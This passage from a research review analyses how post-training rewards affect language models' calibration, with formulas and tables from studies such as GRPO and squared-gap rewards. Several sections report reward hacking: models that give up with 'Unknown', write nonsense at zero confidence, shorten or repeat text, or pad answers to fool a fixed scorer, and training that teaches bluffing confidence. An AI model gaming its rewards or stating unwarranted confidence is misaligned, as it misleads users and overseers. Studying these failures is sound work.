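Cosine similarity measures how closely two such directions align, from 1 (the same) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (opposite). When the base version of Qwen2.5 7B was prompted only to rate its confidence that it could solve a problem, the similarity reached +0.26. When it was prompted to give both a rating and a solution, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this the "Reasoning Contamination Effect".

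The name is stronger than the evidence supports. The combined prompt asked the model to rate its confidence first and then solve the problem, and the researchers recorded the activity at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any of its solution. The experiment therefore shows the effect of a request to solve the problem and cannot show how reasoning affects confidence. A negative cosine similarity also doesn't mean that confident answers were usually wrong, because the ranking of answers also depends on how much the activity varies along each direction, which the cosine doesn't measure.

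Other results in the paper support its more modest conclusion that models contain information about their accuracy that their stated confidence does not reflect. A linear probe's predictions, based on Qwen's activity before it began to answer, had a correlation of 0.80 with the share of 50 attempts that Qwen got right. Miao and Ungar used such probes to decide how far to push stated confidence up or down on each question. On mathematics problems, this reduced the ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. They asked for confidence in a separate run because pushing it while the model was solving the problem made the solutions less accurate.

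A direct test of how reasoning affects a model's confidence has to compare that confidence before and after the model does the work. *Beyond Calibration* found that Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence about mathematics problems became informative only after it had worked through them. Cash and colleagues compared estimates that people and chatbots made before and after several tasks. ChatGPT and Haiku, a small Claude model, were still overconfident afterwards in every study large enough to tell. Sonnet, a larger Claude model, was underconfident beforehand in both of its studies, but overconfident afterwards in one of them. These findings are compatible, since working through a problem can help a model judge which of its answers are more likely to be right while leaving its confidence too high overall.

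The effect of extended reasoning on calibration also appears to depend on the confidence signal. Zhang and colleagues cite *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, a 2025 paper by Yoon and colleagues, as evidence that extended reasoning can improve calibration. Althoubi's results suggest that it worsens calibration for sampling agreement and answer probability. Stated confidence may be more reliable because a model that rates its answer after reasoning can take into account the false starts and contradictions in that reasoning.

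Comparing reasoning with no reasoning does not show whether more reasoning is better. A model that finds a mistake in its work has good reason to change its confidence, but one that keeps defending the same conclusion may only be adding to the effect of its earlier answer. Researchers could separate these cases by interrupting the same chain of reasoning at several points and recording the model's answer and confidence each time. If confidence kept rising after accuracy had levelled off, the extra reasoning would be distorting the model's confidence.

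## How training separates confidence from accuracy

Starting a new conversation removes most of the damage that a user's challenges do to a model's confidence, but not the effects of training. Post-training rewards a model for its answers, usually without requiring its confidence to match its accuracy. Below, p is the chance that an answer is right and q is the confidence the model states in it, so a calibrated model would state q = p.

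### Rewards for correctness alone

The simplest reward is one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing scores higher on average even if p is only 1%. The stated confidence q has no effect on the reward.

A common training method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) shows how this works in practice. The model writes several responses to a question, and training makes each one more or less likely according to its advantage:

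advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If one of eight responses is a lucky guess and the other seven are wrong or abstain, the lucky guess gets an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. Training therefore discourages an honest "I don't know" exactly as much as a false answer.

Kalai and colleagues argue that the benchmarks developers use to compare models create the same incentive, because most of the leading ones also give a point for a right answer and nothing for an abstention. Suppose two models know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One abstains on the other 40, while the other guesses and gets four of them right. The guesser scores higher, 64 to 60, despite making 36 errors while the cautious model made none. Kalai and colleagues compare models that guess to students who bluff on exams, often with specific answers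 such as "September 30" instead of "sometime in autumn". They doubt that adding a few tests of honesty would help while the main benchmarks still penalize caution.

This is an argument about incentives, not an experiment. It explains why models answer when they should abstain, but not why their confidence would stop separating right answers from wrong ones, since the guesser could mark each of its 40 guesses "10% sure" without losing a point.

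However, nothing in the reward keeps q accurate either, so it can drift. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes an anomalous run in which Qwen 2.5 3B was rewarded only for correctness. Its stated confidence settled at about 10% and stayed there for hundreds of steps while its accuracy improved. The paper explains that in such runs the model had begun to use a scale from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 100.

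Training can also raise q, because the reward applies to the whole response, including the words that state the confidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) shows that if right answers tend to come with higher confidence than wrong ones, training that raises accuracy will also raise average confidence. For example, if a model answers a question correctly half the time, stating 90% confidence when it is right and 80% when it is wrong, its average confidence is 85%. If training raises the share of right answers to 70% and changes nothing else, the average rises to 87%.

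Ma and colleagues conclude that improving an overconfident model's accuracy conflicts with improving its calibration. But their proof compares confidence with a fixed level of accuracy, although the same training raises accuracy. In the example, accuracy rose by 20 points and confidence by only 2, so the model became less overconfident. The rise in confidence does harm mainly if it extends to questions on which the model has not improved.

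### Rewards for sounding sure

Now suppose the reward includes a bonus for confidence, with a weight of b. The average reward for an answer is

p + bq

This increases with q for any p, so the best policy is to state 100% confidence in every answer. Exaggerating from q = p to q = 1 earns an extra b(1 − p), so the incentive to exaggerate is strongest for the answers least likely to be right. If b is 0.2, exaggerating earns an extra 0.19 points for an answer with a 5% chance of being right, but only 0.01 for one with a 95% chance.

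Developers don't have to add such a bonus on purpose. Many of them train a reward model, a program that scores responses by predicting which of two responses people would prefer. In the usual version,

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If raters choose the more confident of two otherwise equal responses 60% of the time, the reward model learns to add ln(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41, to the score of a response that sounds sure.

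Training can turn this mild preference into a near-universal pattern. Developers often add a penalty, weighted by β, for moving too far from the original model. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard result that the best policy under this penalty multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(reward / β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If β is 0.1, a bonus of 0.41 for confident wording multiplies its odds by about 58.

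Suppose a model originally writes "I'm sure" with 60% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.65. After such training, it writes "I'm sure" with 99% of its right answers and 96.6% of its wrong ones, and the AUROC falls to 0.51. The model still has the information, because the odds of "I'm sure" are still 3.5 times as high for a right answer as for a wrong one. Someone who can read the model's probabilities could use that difference, but a user who sees a single reply cannot.

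According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, Leng and colleagues showed that the reward models used in one common kind of reinforcement learning often favour highly confident responses, whether or not they are correct. This is good evidence that training can reward unwarranted confidence. It is harder to say how much of a finished model's overconfidence comes from these reward models, because other parts of training also encourage overconfidence.

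### How probability concentrates on one answer

A reward for correctness also changes the answer probabilities themselves. Suppose that on one type of question a model cannot work out which of two answers is right, and the first is right 60% of the time. Training to predict text would lead the model to give the first answer a probability of about 0.6. Under a reward for correctness, giving it with probability s earns

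0.6s + 0.4(1 − s) = 0.4 + 0.2s

This is highest when s is 1. The reward therefore raises a 60% preference to 100%, although the answer is still right only 60% of the time. It also raises a 90% preference to 100%, so the answer probability no longer shows which of the two answers is more likely to be right.

A penalty for moving away from the original model limits the damage. If the penalty's weight, β, is 0.1, the best policy raises the 60% preference to about 92% and the 90% preference to more than 99.99%. Both values are too high, but they stay in the same order. In practice the penalty is often weaker. Xie and colleagues used a weight of 0.001 in the experiment described below, and Ma and colleagues used zero.

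Ma and colleagues also claim, more generally, that without an explicit reward for variety, any model with the best possible accuracy puts all its probability on a single correct response. Their proof shows this only for extreme solutions, which can't be expressed as a mixture of others. The reward itself doesn't require a single response, because a model that is always right earns the full point however it divides its probability among correct responses. Alternating between "Sinclair Lewis" and "It was Lewis" scores as well as always writing the same one.

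The result also assumes that the model can reach the optimum, where it always answers correctly and its certainty is justified. Overconfidence could then arise only on other questions. Ma and colleagues argue that near-certainty carries over to similar questions because the model's internal scores change smoothly as the question changes, even though the right answer can change abruptly. This is plausible, but they don't prove that it happens on the questions people ask.

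In one experiment, a model's confidence rose faster than it should have during training. Researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, which had already been through post-training, on mathematics problems with a reward for correctness. On 30 difficult competition problems, its average confidence rose from about 88% to more than 98%, while its accuracy reached only about 42%. The variance of its confidence also fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, making the values harder to tell apart.

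### Confidence as the reward

Some researchers have gone further and used the model's confidence as the entire reward, so that they can train it without anyone having to supply the correct answers.

In *Learning to Reason Without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for its "self-certainty", which measures how far its next-token probabilities are from being equal across the vocabulary. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems without using the answers. The table compares the result with ordinary training on the right answers.

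| Test | Before training | Reward for correctness | Reward for self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 67.3% | 82.6% | 79.2% |
| Competition mathematics | 54.4% | 63.6% | 61.2% |
| Writing programs | 9.3% | 8.5% | 15.3% |
| Predicting a program's output | 23.6% | 34.1% | 41.6% |

In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead reward the model for low entropy, that is, for concentrating its probability on few tokens. This training raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 76.2% to 82.3% on one set of competition problems and from 11% to 27% on a set of 30 harder problems. Rewarding the model only for putting its answer in the required format raised accuracy to 77.4% and 15.6%, so better formatting explains only part of the gain.

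In most of these tests, Prabhudesai and colleagues trained the models on the same questions they used to evaluate them, although without the answers. They used separate questions only for school mathematics, where the confidence reward did worse than the formatting reward for three of the six models, though by small margins. They acknowledge that their method could "fail catastrophically" if a model is confidently wrong.

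He and colleagues explain both the gains and the danger. They analyse a reward for agreeing with the answer that the model gives most often. If s is the probability of that answer, one full round of training changes it to

new s = s e^(1/β) / (s e^(1/β) + 1 − s)

With β at 1, an answer's probability rises from 60% to 80%, then 92%, then 97%. This helps only when the most common answer is right. Suppose a model gives its most common answer to each of ten questions 60% of the time, and when that answer is wrong, it gives the right one 30% of the time. If the most common answer is right on seven questions, training raises the accuracy of a single attempt from 51% to 70%. If it is right on only three, accuracy falls from 39% to 30%. Confidence rises from 60% to 100% in both cases, and a majority vote among the untrained model's answers would have given the same final accuracy.

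Experiments on single problems fit this account. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on each of 25 mathematics problems separately, rewarding the model for being confident. On 22 of them, its main answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and only its confidence grew. On the other three, the main answer changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once. Training on six problems where the model's most confident attempts were mostly wrong still corrected its answers to two other problems. But these were the same two it had corrected when trained on them directly, so they are a favourable sample.

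On a large set of problems, rewarding agreement at first worked at least as well as rewarding correctness, but later accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. He and colleagues tried five confidence rewards with many different settings, and nearly all of them eventually failed, with even the most stable settings failing after about 1,000 steps. Rewarding the probability of the whole response made responses too short, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average entropy led the model to repeat itself, since repeated text is easy to predict. Performance declined more slowly with rewards based on self-certainty and majority voting.

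*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) tested whether wrong majority answers cause the decline. It compared training on true answers, on majority answers, and on majority answers with the wrong ones removed. Training on all the majority answers improved performance at first, but performance then dropped sharply. The majority answers became less accurate before that drop. Removing the wrong ones kept training stable. This is strong evidence of a loop in which errors produce rewards for more errors. The result helps explain the decline more than prevent it, because removing the wrong answers requires knowing which they are.

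He et al. also found that training was stable on 128 problems or fewer but failed on 512 or more. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) offers an explanation. Some of a model's parameters affect mainly one problem, while others, such as those behind a general preference for a certain number, affect all of them. When the model trains on N problems, parameters specific to one problem receive 1/N of the training signal, but shared parameters receive a signal from every problem. With many problems, a shared preference therefore has time to grow before the model settles on a separate answer to each one. In extreme cases, the model gives the same answer to every problem.

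In Ding's simplified model, this happens when the number of problems exceeds roughly

ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln(F* / F))

Here δ is the size of the random disturbance that starts the shared preference, and λ is how strongly shared parameters affect each answer. F is how fast training strengthens the model's initial preferences, and F* is its maximum. With two possible answers and three attempts per problem, F = s(1 − s)(2s − 1), where s is the share of the time the model gives its preferred answer. F peaks when s is about 79%. Models that start out less certain are more vulnerable. If a model initially gives its preferred answers 70% of the time instead of 60%, and nothing else changes, the critical number of problems is about five times as large.

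Ding also tested the idea on a small Transformer, the kind of network used in language models. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. Both results support the mechanism. The theory's forecasts ranked runs by risk, but they predicted individual outcomes no more accurately than a rule that always predicted collapse.

Some evidence suggests that confidence can stay informative when a model is trained on it. Zhao and colleagues trained one model on self-certainty and another on correctness. The first was more confident overall, yet its self-certainty separated right answers from wrong ones better than the second model's did. They computed the reward from the model as it changed. When they scored answers with a fixed copy of the original model instead, training failed after about 100 updates, because the model learned to raise its score by adding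 an already solved problem to its answer. The good result may also reflect only the early phase of training that He and colleagues describe. They too found that self-certainty was among the slowest rewards to fail.

### Base models and their tuned versions

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured the combined effect of post-training by comparing six base models with the assistants made from them, using multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They tested each assistant both with the plain prompt they gave the base model and with the usual chat format, which marks the user's and the assistant's turns. The table shows accuracy and the ECE of answer probability.

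| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, assistant in chat format | ECE, base | ECE, assistant with plain prompt | ECE, assistant in chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 69% | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 79% | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% | 73% | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% | 83% | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% | 58% | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
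| Gemma 3 27B | 73% | 74% | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Every assistant was more accurate but worse calibrated than its base model. Post-training raised the average expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.06 to 0.19, and the chat format added another 0.03, so the format explains little of the difference. Model size alone doesn't explain it either, since the increase varied greatly between the two smallest models and the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

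The other signals also got worse. When the researchers asked about each of the four options in turn, the average ECE of P(True) rose from 0.10 in the base models to 0.29 in the assistants in chat format. The ECE of stated percentages rose from 0.39 to 0.61, and that of the seven-step verbal scale from 0.34 to 0.50. The base models' percentages were already poor, so post-training can't explain all the error in stated confidence. The increases were similar for all the signals, including answer probability, which counts against the idea that answer probability is unaffected by reward, at least in its calibration.

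These comparisons cannot show which stage of post-training caused the problem, because each assistant had been through several. Without AUROC figures, they also cannot show whether the assistants became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones or whether their confidence scores only became more extreme.

### Imitation, rewards and preferences compared

Xie and colleagues separated the stages by training one model in three ways on the same questions. They began with the assistant version of Qwen3-4B and took 5,000 training examples for each of seven tasks, which included yes-or-no questions, news classification, school mathematics and trivia. Each version trained for 1,600 steps:

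1. The imitation version learned to reproduce correct answers. For mathematics and trivia, these were correct solutions that the model itself had written. Imitating the solutions supplied with the mathematics problems lowered its accuracy there from 92.5% to 83.1%, while imitating its own correct solutions raised it to 94.6%.
2. The reward version used GRPO, with one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one.
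3. The preference version learned to favour a correct answer over a rejected one.

The confidence signal was the answer probability for the four tasks with fixed options and P(True) for the others. The table shows averages over the seven tasks.

| Version | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Imitation | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| Reward | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
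| Preference | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Imitation clearly did best on every measure. Xie and colleagues' figures show less reliable confidence only in the AUROC of the preference version, although they write in their summary that both reward and preference training degraded reliability. Both kinds of training lowered the ECE. The researchers attribute this to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between accuracy and excessive confidence. That would explain the reward version, where accuracy rose by 2.4 points and the ECE fell by 0.028, but only about two-thirds of the fall for the preference version.

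The experiment can show only limited evidence of harm from reinforcement learning, because the starting model's developers had already trained it that way and further training may have done little extra damage. The test also favoured imitation, because its questions came from the same seven benchmarks as the training examples. Some of those examples had the model judge whether its own mathematics and trivia answers were correct. A model could learn how often it errs on these tasks without becoming better at judging itself on others.

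Nearly all of the drop in average AUROC after preference training came from school mathematics, where AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.629. For mathematics and trivia, the rejected response in each training pair was an empty string, so training on those tasks never contrasted a right answer with a plausible wrong one. Preference training with realistic errors might have had a different effect.

In the reward version, the average AUROC fell from 0.795 to 0.778 on the four tasks that used answer probability, but rose from 0.822 to 0.851 on the three that used P(True). The reward also gave the model a point for each correct "yes" or "no" when it judged its own answers. So the signal improved where the reward applied to it directly and declined slightly where the reward applied only to answers.

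That reward still left P(True) badly calibrated. If a type of answer is right with chance p, saying "yes" with probability s earns sp + (1 − s)(1 − p) on average. The model therefore earns the most by always saying "yes" when p is above 50% and always saying "no" when it is below. The trivia results follow this rule closely. The table splits each version's answers into ten equal groups, ordered by P(True).

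| Group, from least to most confident | Reward: share right | Reward: average P(True) | Imitation: share right | Imitation: average P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 14% | 0.00 | 5% | 0.12 |
| 3rd | 17% | 0.00 | 15% | 0.23 |
| 5th | 44% | 0.01 | 44% | 0.46 |
| 6th | 67% | 0.96 | 64% | 0.64 |
| 8th | 89% | 1.00 | 91% | 0.86 |
| 10th | 96% | 1.00 | 98% | 0.94 |

After reward training, P(True) jumps from almost 0 to almost 1 as accuracy passes 50%. After imitation training, it rises gradually, roughly in line with accuracy. Although the reward-trained model's extreme values are badly calibrated, they rank trivia answers better than the starting model's values do, with an AUROC of 0.869 compared with 0.829.

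### Which losses a new scale can repair

Rescaling could correct much of the overconfidence in the starting Qwen3-4B. On the yes-or-no questions, nine of the ten confidence groups had an average answer probability of 1.000 to three decimal places, yet the share of right answers in those groups rose steadily from 65% to nearly 100%. The differences in probability that tracked accuracy were in the later decimal places, and rescaling could spread them out again.

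Xie and colleagues show how a distorted confidence scale affects when a model searches for information. They had the model answer trivia questions from memory and look up documents only if P(True) was below a threshold. With the starting model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a search only from 25% to 31%, because few answers had a P(True) between those values. With the imitation version, the share rose from 2% to 84%. At a threshold of 0.7, this version searched on 58% of questions and achieved 95% of the accuracy gain it got from searching every time.

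The two versions' accuracy gains were much closer when they searched about equally often. The starting model gained 7.9 points by searching on 21.5% of questions, and the imitation version gained 8.3 points by searching on 19.4%. Much of imitation's practical advantage therefore came from a confidence scale that was easier to use. Thresholds very close to 1 might have given the starting model some of the same control over how often it searched.

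Ma and colleagues' results suggest that reward for correctness can also weaken the ranking, which rescaling cannot repair. The table gives averages over five sets of mathematics problems before and after they trained Qwen3-8B. The AUROCs are averages of their results for each set. (Their own summary gives 0.796 for the first, which doesn't match those results.)

| Signal | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
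|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability, before | 49% | 0.311 | 0.776 |
| Answer probability, after | 60% | 0.248 | 0.749 |
| Stated confidence, before | 46% | 0.435 | 0.609 |
| Stated confidence, after | 57% | 0.372 | 0.532 |

Training improved the ECE of both signals. But stated confidence had ranked right answers above wrong ones only moderately well before training, and afterward it was close to useless for this, with a lower AUROC on all five sets. Answer probability lost less of its ability to rank answers, as the fifth hypothesis predicts. The size of these losses is uncertain because two of the sets contain only 30 problems each.

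Rewarding correctness does not always weaken the link between confidence and accuracy. In the same study, Ma and colleagues also trained the model to write programs, again with a reward for correctness, and the AUROC rose on all three sets of test problems, from 0.634 to 0.693, from 0.659 to 0.788 and from 0.802 to 0.821. Xie and colleagues' average was nearly unchanged. The first half of the third hypothesis holds for stated confidence on mathematics problems but fails for programming.

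Even when training makes a model's confidence worse at ranking correct answers above wrong ones, information about correctness may survive elsewhere in the model. Ma and colleagues trained a small network to predict correctness from the token probabilities of the model they had trained on mathematics. It reached an AUROC of only 0.575, and they concluded that reward training had distorted the model's internal representation. But the low score is better evidence of the small network's limits than of what the model had lost. The network was not given the model's internal activity, and the same model's ordinary answer probability had an AUROC of 0.749.

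## Whether training can restore informative confidence

A reward for correctness alone does not depend on the confidence a model states, so an obvious remedy is to include that confidence in the reward. Developers can also leave the model unchanged and correct its confidence afterwards. Both methods need answers that someone has marked right or wrong.

### A reward for accurate probabilities

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, give a model a point for a right answer and subtract the squared gap between its stated confidence and the outcome:

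reward = z − (q − z)²

Here z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer therefore earns 2q − q², and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has a chance p of being right, the average is

average reward = p(2q − q²) − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q = p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model does best by stating the true chance, which gives an average reward of p². If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.36 when the model states 60%, but only 0.24 when it states 95%.

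Since p² grows with p, the most likely answer still has the highest expected reward. If "Sinclair Lewis" has a 72% chance of being right and "Upton Sinclair" has an 18% chance, their expected rewards are 0.52 and 0.03 when the model states its confidence honestly.

Without the point for correctness, an answer with honest confidence scores −p(1 − p) on average, which is −0.25 for a coin toss and zero for an answer that is certain to be wrong. A model could therefore get a perfect score by writing nonsense with a confidence of 0. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the squared gap alone, it learned to do this, and its accuracy fell to zero.

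Not every proper scoring rule works, even with the point for correctness. With the logarithmic score, an honest answer earns

average reward = p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

Under the logarithmic score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right earns −0.19 on average, while a surely wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0. The surely wrong answer earns more until the chance of being right reaches about 65%. At a low confidence q, a right answer has a larger penalty than a wrong one, and to avoid rewarding wrong answers, the difference must never exceed the one point given for correctness. For the squared gap, the difference is (1 − q)² − q², or 1 − 2q, which is at most 1. For the logarithmic score, it is ln((1 − q) / q), which grows without limit as q approaches 0.

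Damani and colleagues confirmed this with a guessing game. A model saw up to five random draws from five options and was asked to predict the next one, but it could also give an invalid answer. With the logarithmic score, it gave the invalid answer with a confidence of 0 almost every time. With the squared gap, it kept guessing, was right 34.4% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02.

### Results on familiar and unfamiliar questions

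For their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that each require information from two paragraphs. They removed none, one or both of these paragraphs, so the model often had to guess. After answering, the model analyzed its uncertainty in writing and then stated its confidence as a number. The table shows results for this stated confidence. The unfamiliar questions came from six other sets, covering trivia, obscure facts, common sense, graduate-level science and mathematics.

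| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, unfamiliar | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness and squared gap | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The new reward barely reduced accuracy on HotpotQA and made stated confidence useful for ranking answers, which supports the second half of the third hypothesis. On unfamiliar questions, stated confidence ranked answers almost as well, but it was less well calibrated, with an ECE seven times as high.

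This result does not quite show that training restores informative confidence, because the base model's stated confidence was barely informative to begin with. The comparison also slightly disadvantages the model trained on correctness alone, which did not state its confidence during training. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* avoids both problems. It tests Gemma 4 E2B, a small assistant model that stated its confidence throughout training, on a similar version of HotpotQA. The model's AUROC was 0.74 before training, 0.52 after training on correctness alone, and 0.73 after training on correctness and the squared gap. Training on correctness alone therefore removed nearly all the information in the model's stated confidence, which adding the squared gap preserved.

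In the same paper, Qwen3 4B showed the opposite pattern on mathematics, where its confidence ranked answers better after training on correctness alone. But more than half of that version's responses had an invalid format, so the comparison is unreliable.

The improvement in Damani and colleagues' experiment came mainly from the reward rather than the written analysis. When they asked the model trained on correctness alone to analyse its uncertainty, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the model trained with the new reward to skip the analysis, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09, and its responses were less than half as long. *RL-ARC* (2026), a later method, builds on the same reward and also uses the confidence the model states during its reasoning.

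### Rewards that pay a model to give up

*On the effectiveness of reward functions* tested what happens when a deliberate error gets a higher reward than an honest attempt. The table shows how often Qwen 2.5 3B answered HotpotQA questions correctly after training with different rewards. The harder questions lacked one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer them. If a model's chance of being right is below the value in the second column, it gets a higher reward by giving up.

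| Reward | Giving up pays below | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | never | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus squared gap | never | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared gap | 50% | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 65% | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Squared gap alone | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Doubling the weight of the squared gap made the model give up on some questions, often by replying "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. It lost about a sixth of its right answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. Reducing the weight of the logarithmic score to about 0.19 prevented this, because the penalty could then not exceed the point for a correct answer at any confidence the model could state.

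A model doesn't always exploit a reward when it can. The doubled squared gap did no harm to Qwen 2.5 3B on one set of mathematics problems but reduced its accuracy to zero on another. Damani and colleagues also saw no collapse when they used the logarithmic score on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for the squared gap. Nobody has yet explained why the results differ, so a developer who uses such a reward risks a collapse in accuracy.

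The paper counts every "Unknown" as a wrong answer, but a user might prefer it to a guess that is probably false. It is sensible for a model to abstain below 50% confidence if abstaining does no harm and a false answer does as much harm as a right one does good. Scoring honest guesses is closely related to scoring abstention. Kalai and colleagues proposed an exam in which a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points. A guess then raises the expected score only if its chance of being right exceeds t. With t at 75%, a wrong answer loses three points.

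Now suppose a model states its confidence q once, and the examiners apply every threshold from 0 to 1, counting the model as having answered wherever q exceeds t. If they give each threshold a weight of 2(1 − t), a right answer earns

∫₀^q 2(1 − t) dt = 2q − q²

and a wrong one loses

∫₀^q 2t dt = q²

Damani and colleagues use exactly these rewards, so their reward is equivalent to testing a model at many levels of caution at once. Users can therefore choose their own threshold later.

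### A good reward does not guarantee good training

The proof shows which confidence earns the most reward, but training may not reach it. Qwen 2.5 3B's confidence sometimes settled near 10%, apparently because the model misinterpreted the confidence scale. This happened even with the squared-gap reward, which should have corrected the mistake.

The formula for the average reward suggests why it did not. If a model is right 42% of the time, stating 95% for every answer earns −0.10 on average, stating 10% earns 0.07, and stating 42% earns 0.18. A model that starts out almost certain of everything therefore earns more if it misreads the scale and writes "10". To improve further, it would have to try numbers around 40, which it may no longer do once training has made "10" nearly automatic. In one late example, the model expressed confidence in its answer in its written analysis but still gave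 the number 10.

The researchers left these runs out of their main results, and the problem mostly did not return when they repeated the training. The problem is easy to detect because average confidence stays near 10% while accuracy rises, but a developer who looked only at the reward might miss it.

The choice of reward also affects accuracy during training. The same paper compared several rewards that are all highest for honest answers but punish overconfidence to different degrees. On one set of medium-difficulty mathematics problems, Qwen 2.5 3B reached 39% accuracy when rewarded for correctness alone, 38% with the squared gap, and 23% with a reward that punished overconfidence more severely. The researchers suggest that a severe penalty favours low-confidence responses early in training. These are less often right, so the model has fewer right answers to learn from.

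### Training answers and confidence separately

Ma and colleagues describe a conflict between accuracy and calibration, while Damani and colleagues prove that one reward serves both. The two results concern different quantities, though they seem to contradict each other.

The model in the earlier example is right half the time, with 90% confidence in its right answers and 80% in its wrong ones. Ma and colleagues compare its average confidence, 85%, with its average accuracy, 50%. One way to lower the average confidence is to make wrong responses more common, because they have the lower confidence. Damani and colleagues' reward compares each response's confidence with whether that response is right. The squared gap is 0.01 for a right response and 0.64 for a wrong one, so this measure of calibration also favours right responses and no longer conflicts with accuracy.

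Another difficulty is that Damani and colleagues' reward gives the model only a weak incentive to get hard questions right once it has learned to state low confidence on them. A right answer earns 2q more than a wrong one with the same confidence q, which is 1.8 points at 90% confidence but only 0.2 at 10%. The best policy is still to answer as well as possible, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards should offset part of this effect.

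Ma and colleagues' results fit this account. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with several rewards and asked each version to state its confidence. On the three easier test sets, the version trained with Damani and colleagues' reward was more accurate on average than the version trained on correctness alone (75% compared with 73%). On the two hardest sets it was less accurate (28% compared with 34%), though this is weak evidence because each of those sets has only 30 problems. It was also less accurate on two sets of program-writing tasks (26.7% compared with 32.0%, and 24.8% compared with 27.8%).

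Their remedy is to give the answer and the confidence different rewards:

1. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a separator, then its confidence.
2. The reward for correctness changes only the probabilities of the tokens before the separator.
3. The reward for confidence changes only the probabilities of the tokens after it. This reward is the negative of the gap between the stated confidence and a target.
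4. The target is a mixture of the response's own outcome and the share of right answers among eight responses to the same question.

The share of right answers is a steadier guide than a single outcome. If the model gets a question right five times out of eight, the share is 0.625 for all eight responses, while each single outcome is either 0 or 1. Separation also removes the incentive to give up, because changing the answer cannot raise the reward for confidence.

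| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC, 500 problems | AUROC, first hard set | AUROC, second hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.475 | 0.556 | 0.568 |
| Damani and colleagues' reward | 56.5% | 0.139 | 0.782 | 0.823 | 0.621 |
| Separate rewards | 60.8% | 0.128 | 0.861 | 0.914 | 0.951 |

The accuracy and ECE figures are averages over all five sets of mathematics problems. Separate rewards gave the best result on every measure, though calibration was only slightly better than with Damani and colleagues' reward. When Ma and colleagues recombined the two rewards but kept the rest of their method, accuracy fell to 57.3% and the ECE doubled to 0.258.

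They prove that separate training leads to accurate confidence under a proper scoring rule, but their reward uses the unsquared gap between stated confidence and its target, which is not a proper scoring rule. If the target were only the response's own outcome, the best policy would be to state 100% when the response is more likely right than wrong and 0% when it is more likely wrong, as with the reward that Xie and colleagues gave for "yes" or "no". Including the share of right answers in the target makes the best policy less extreme but does not fully correct it. If the two parts of the target had equal weight, a model that was right 75% of the time and could not tell its right responses from its wrong ones would do best to state about 88%. Squaring the gap would solve this problem.

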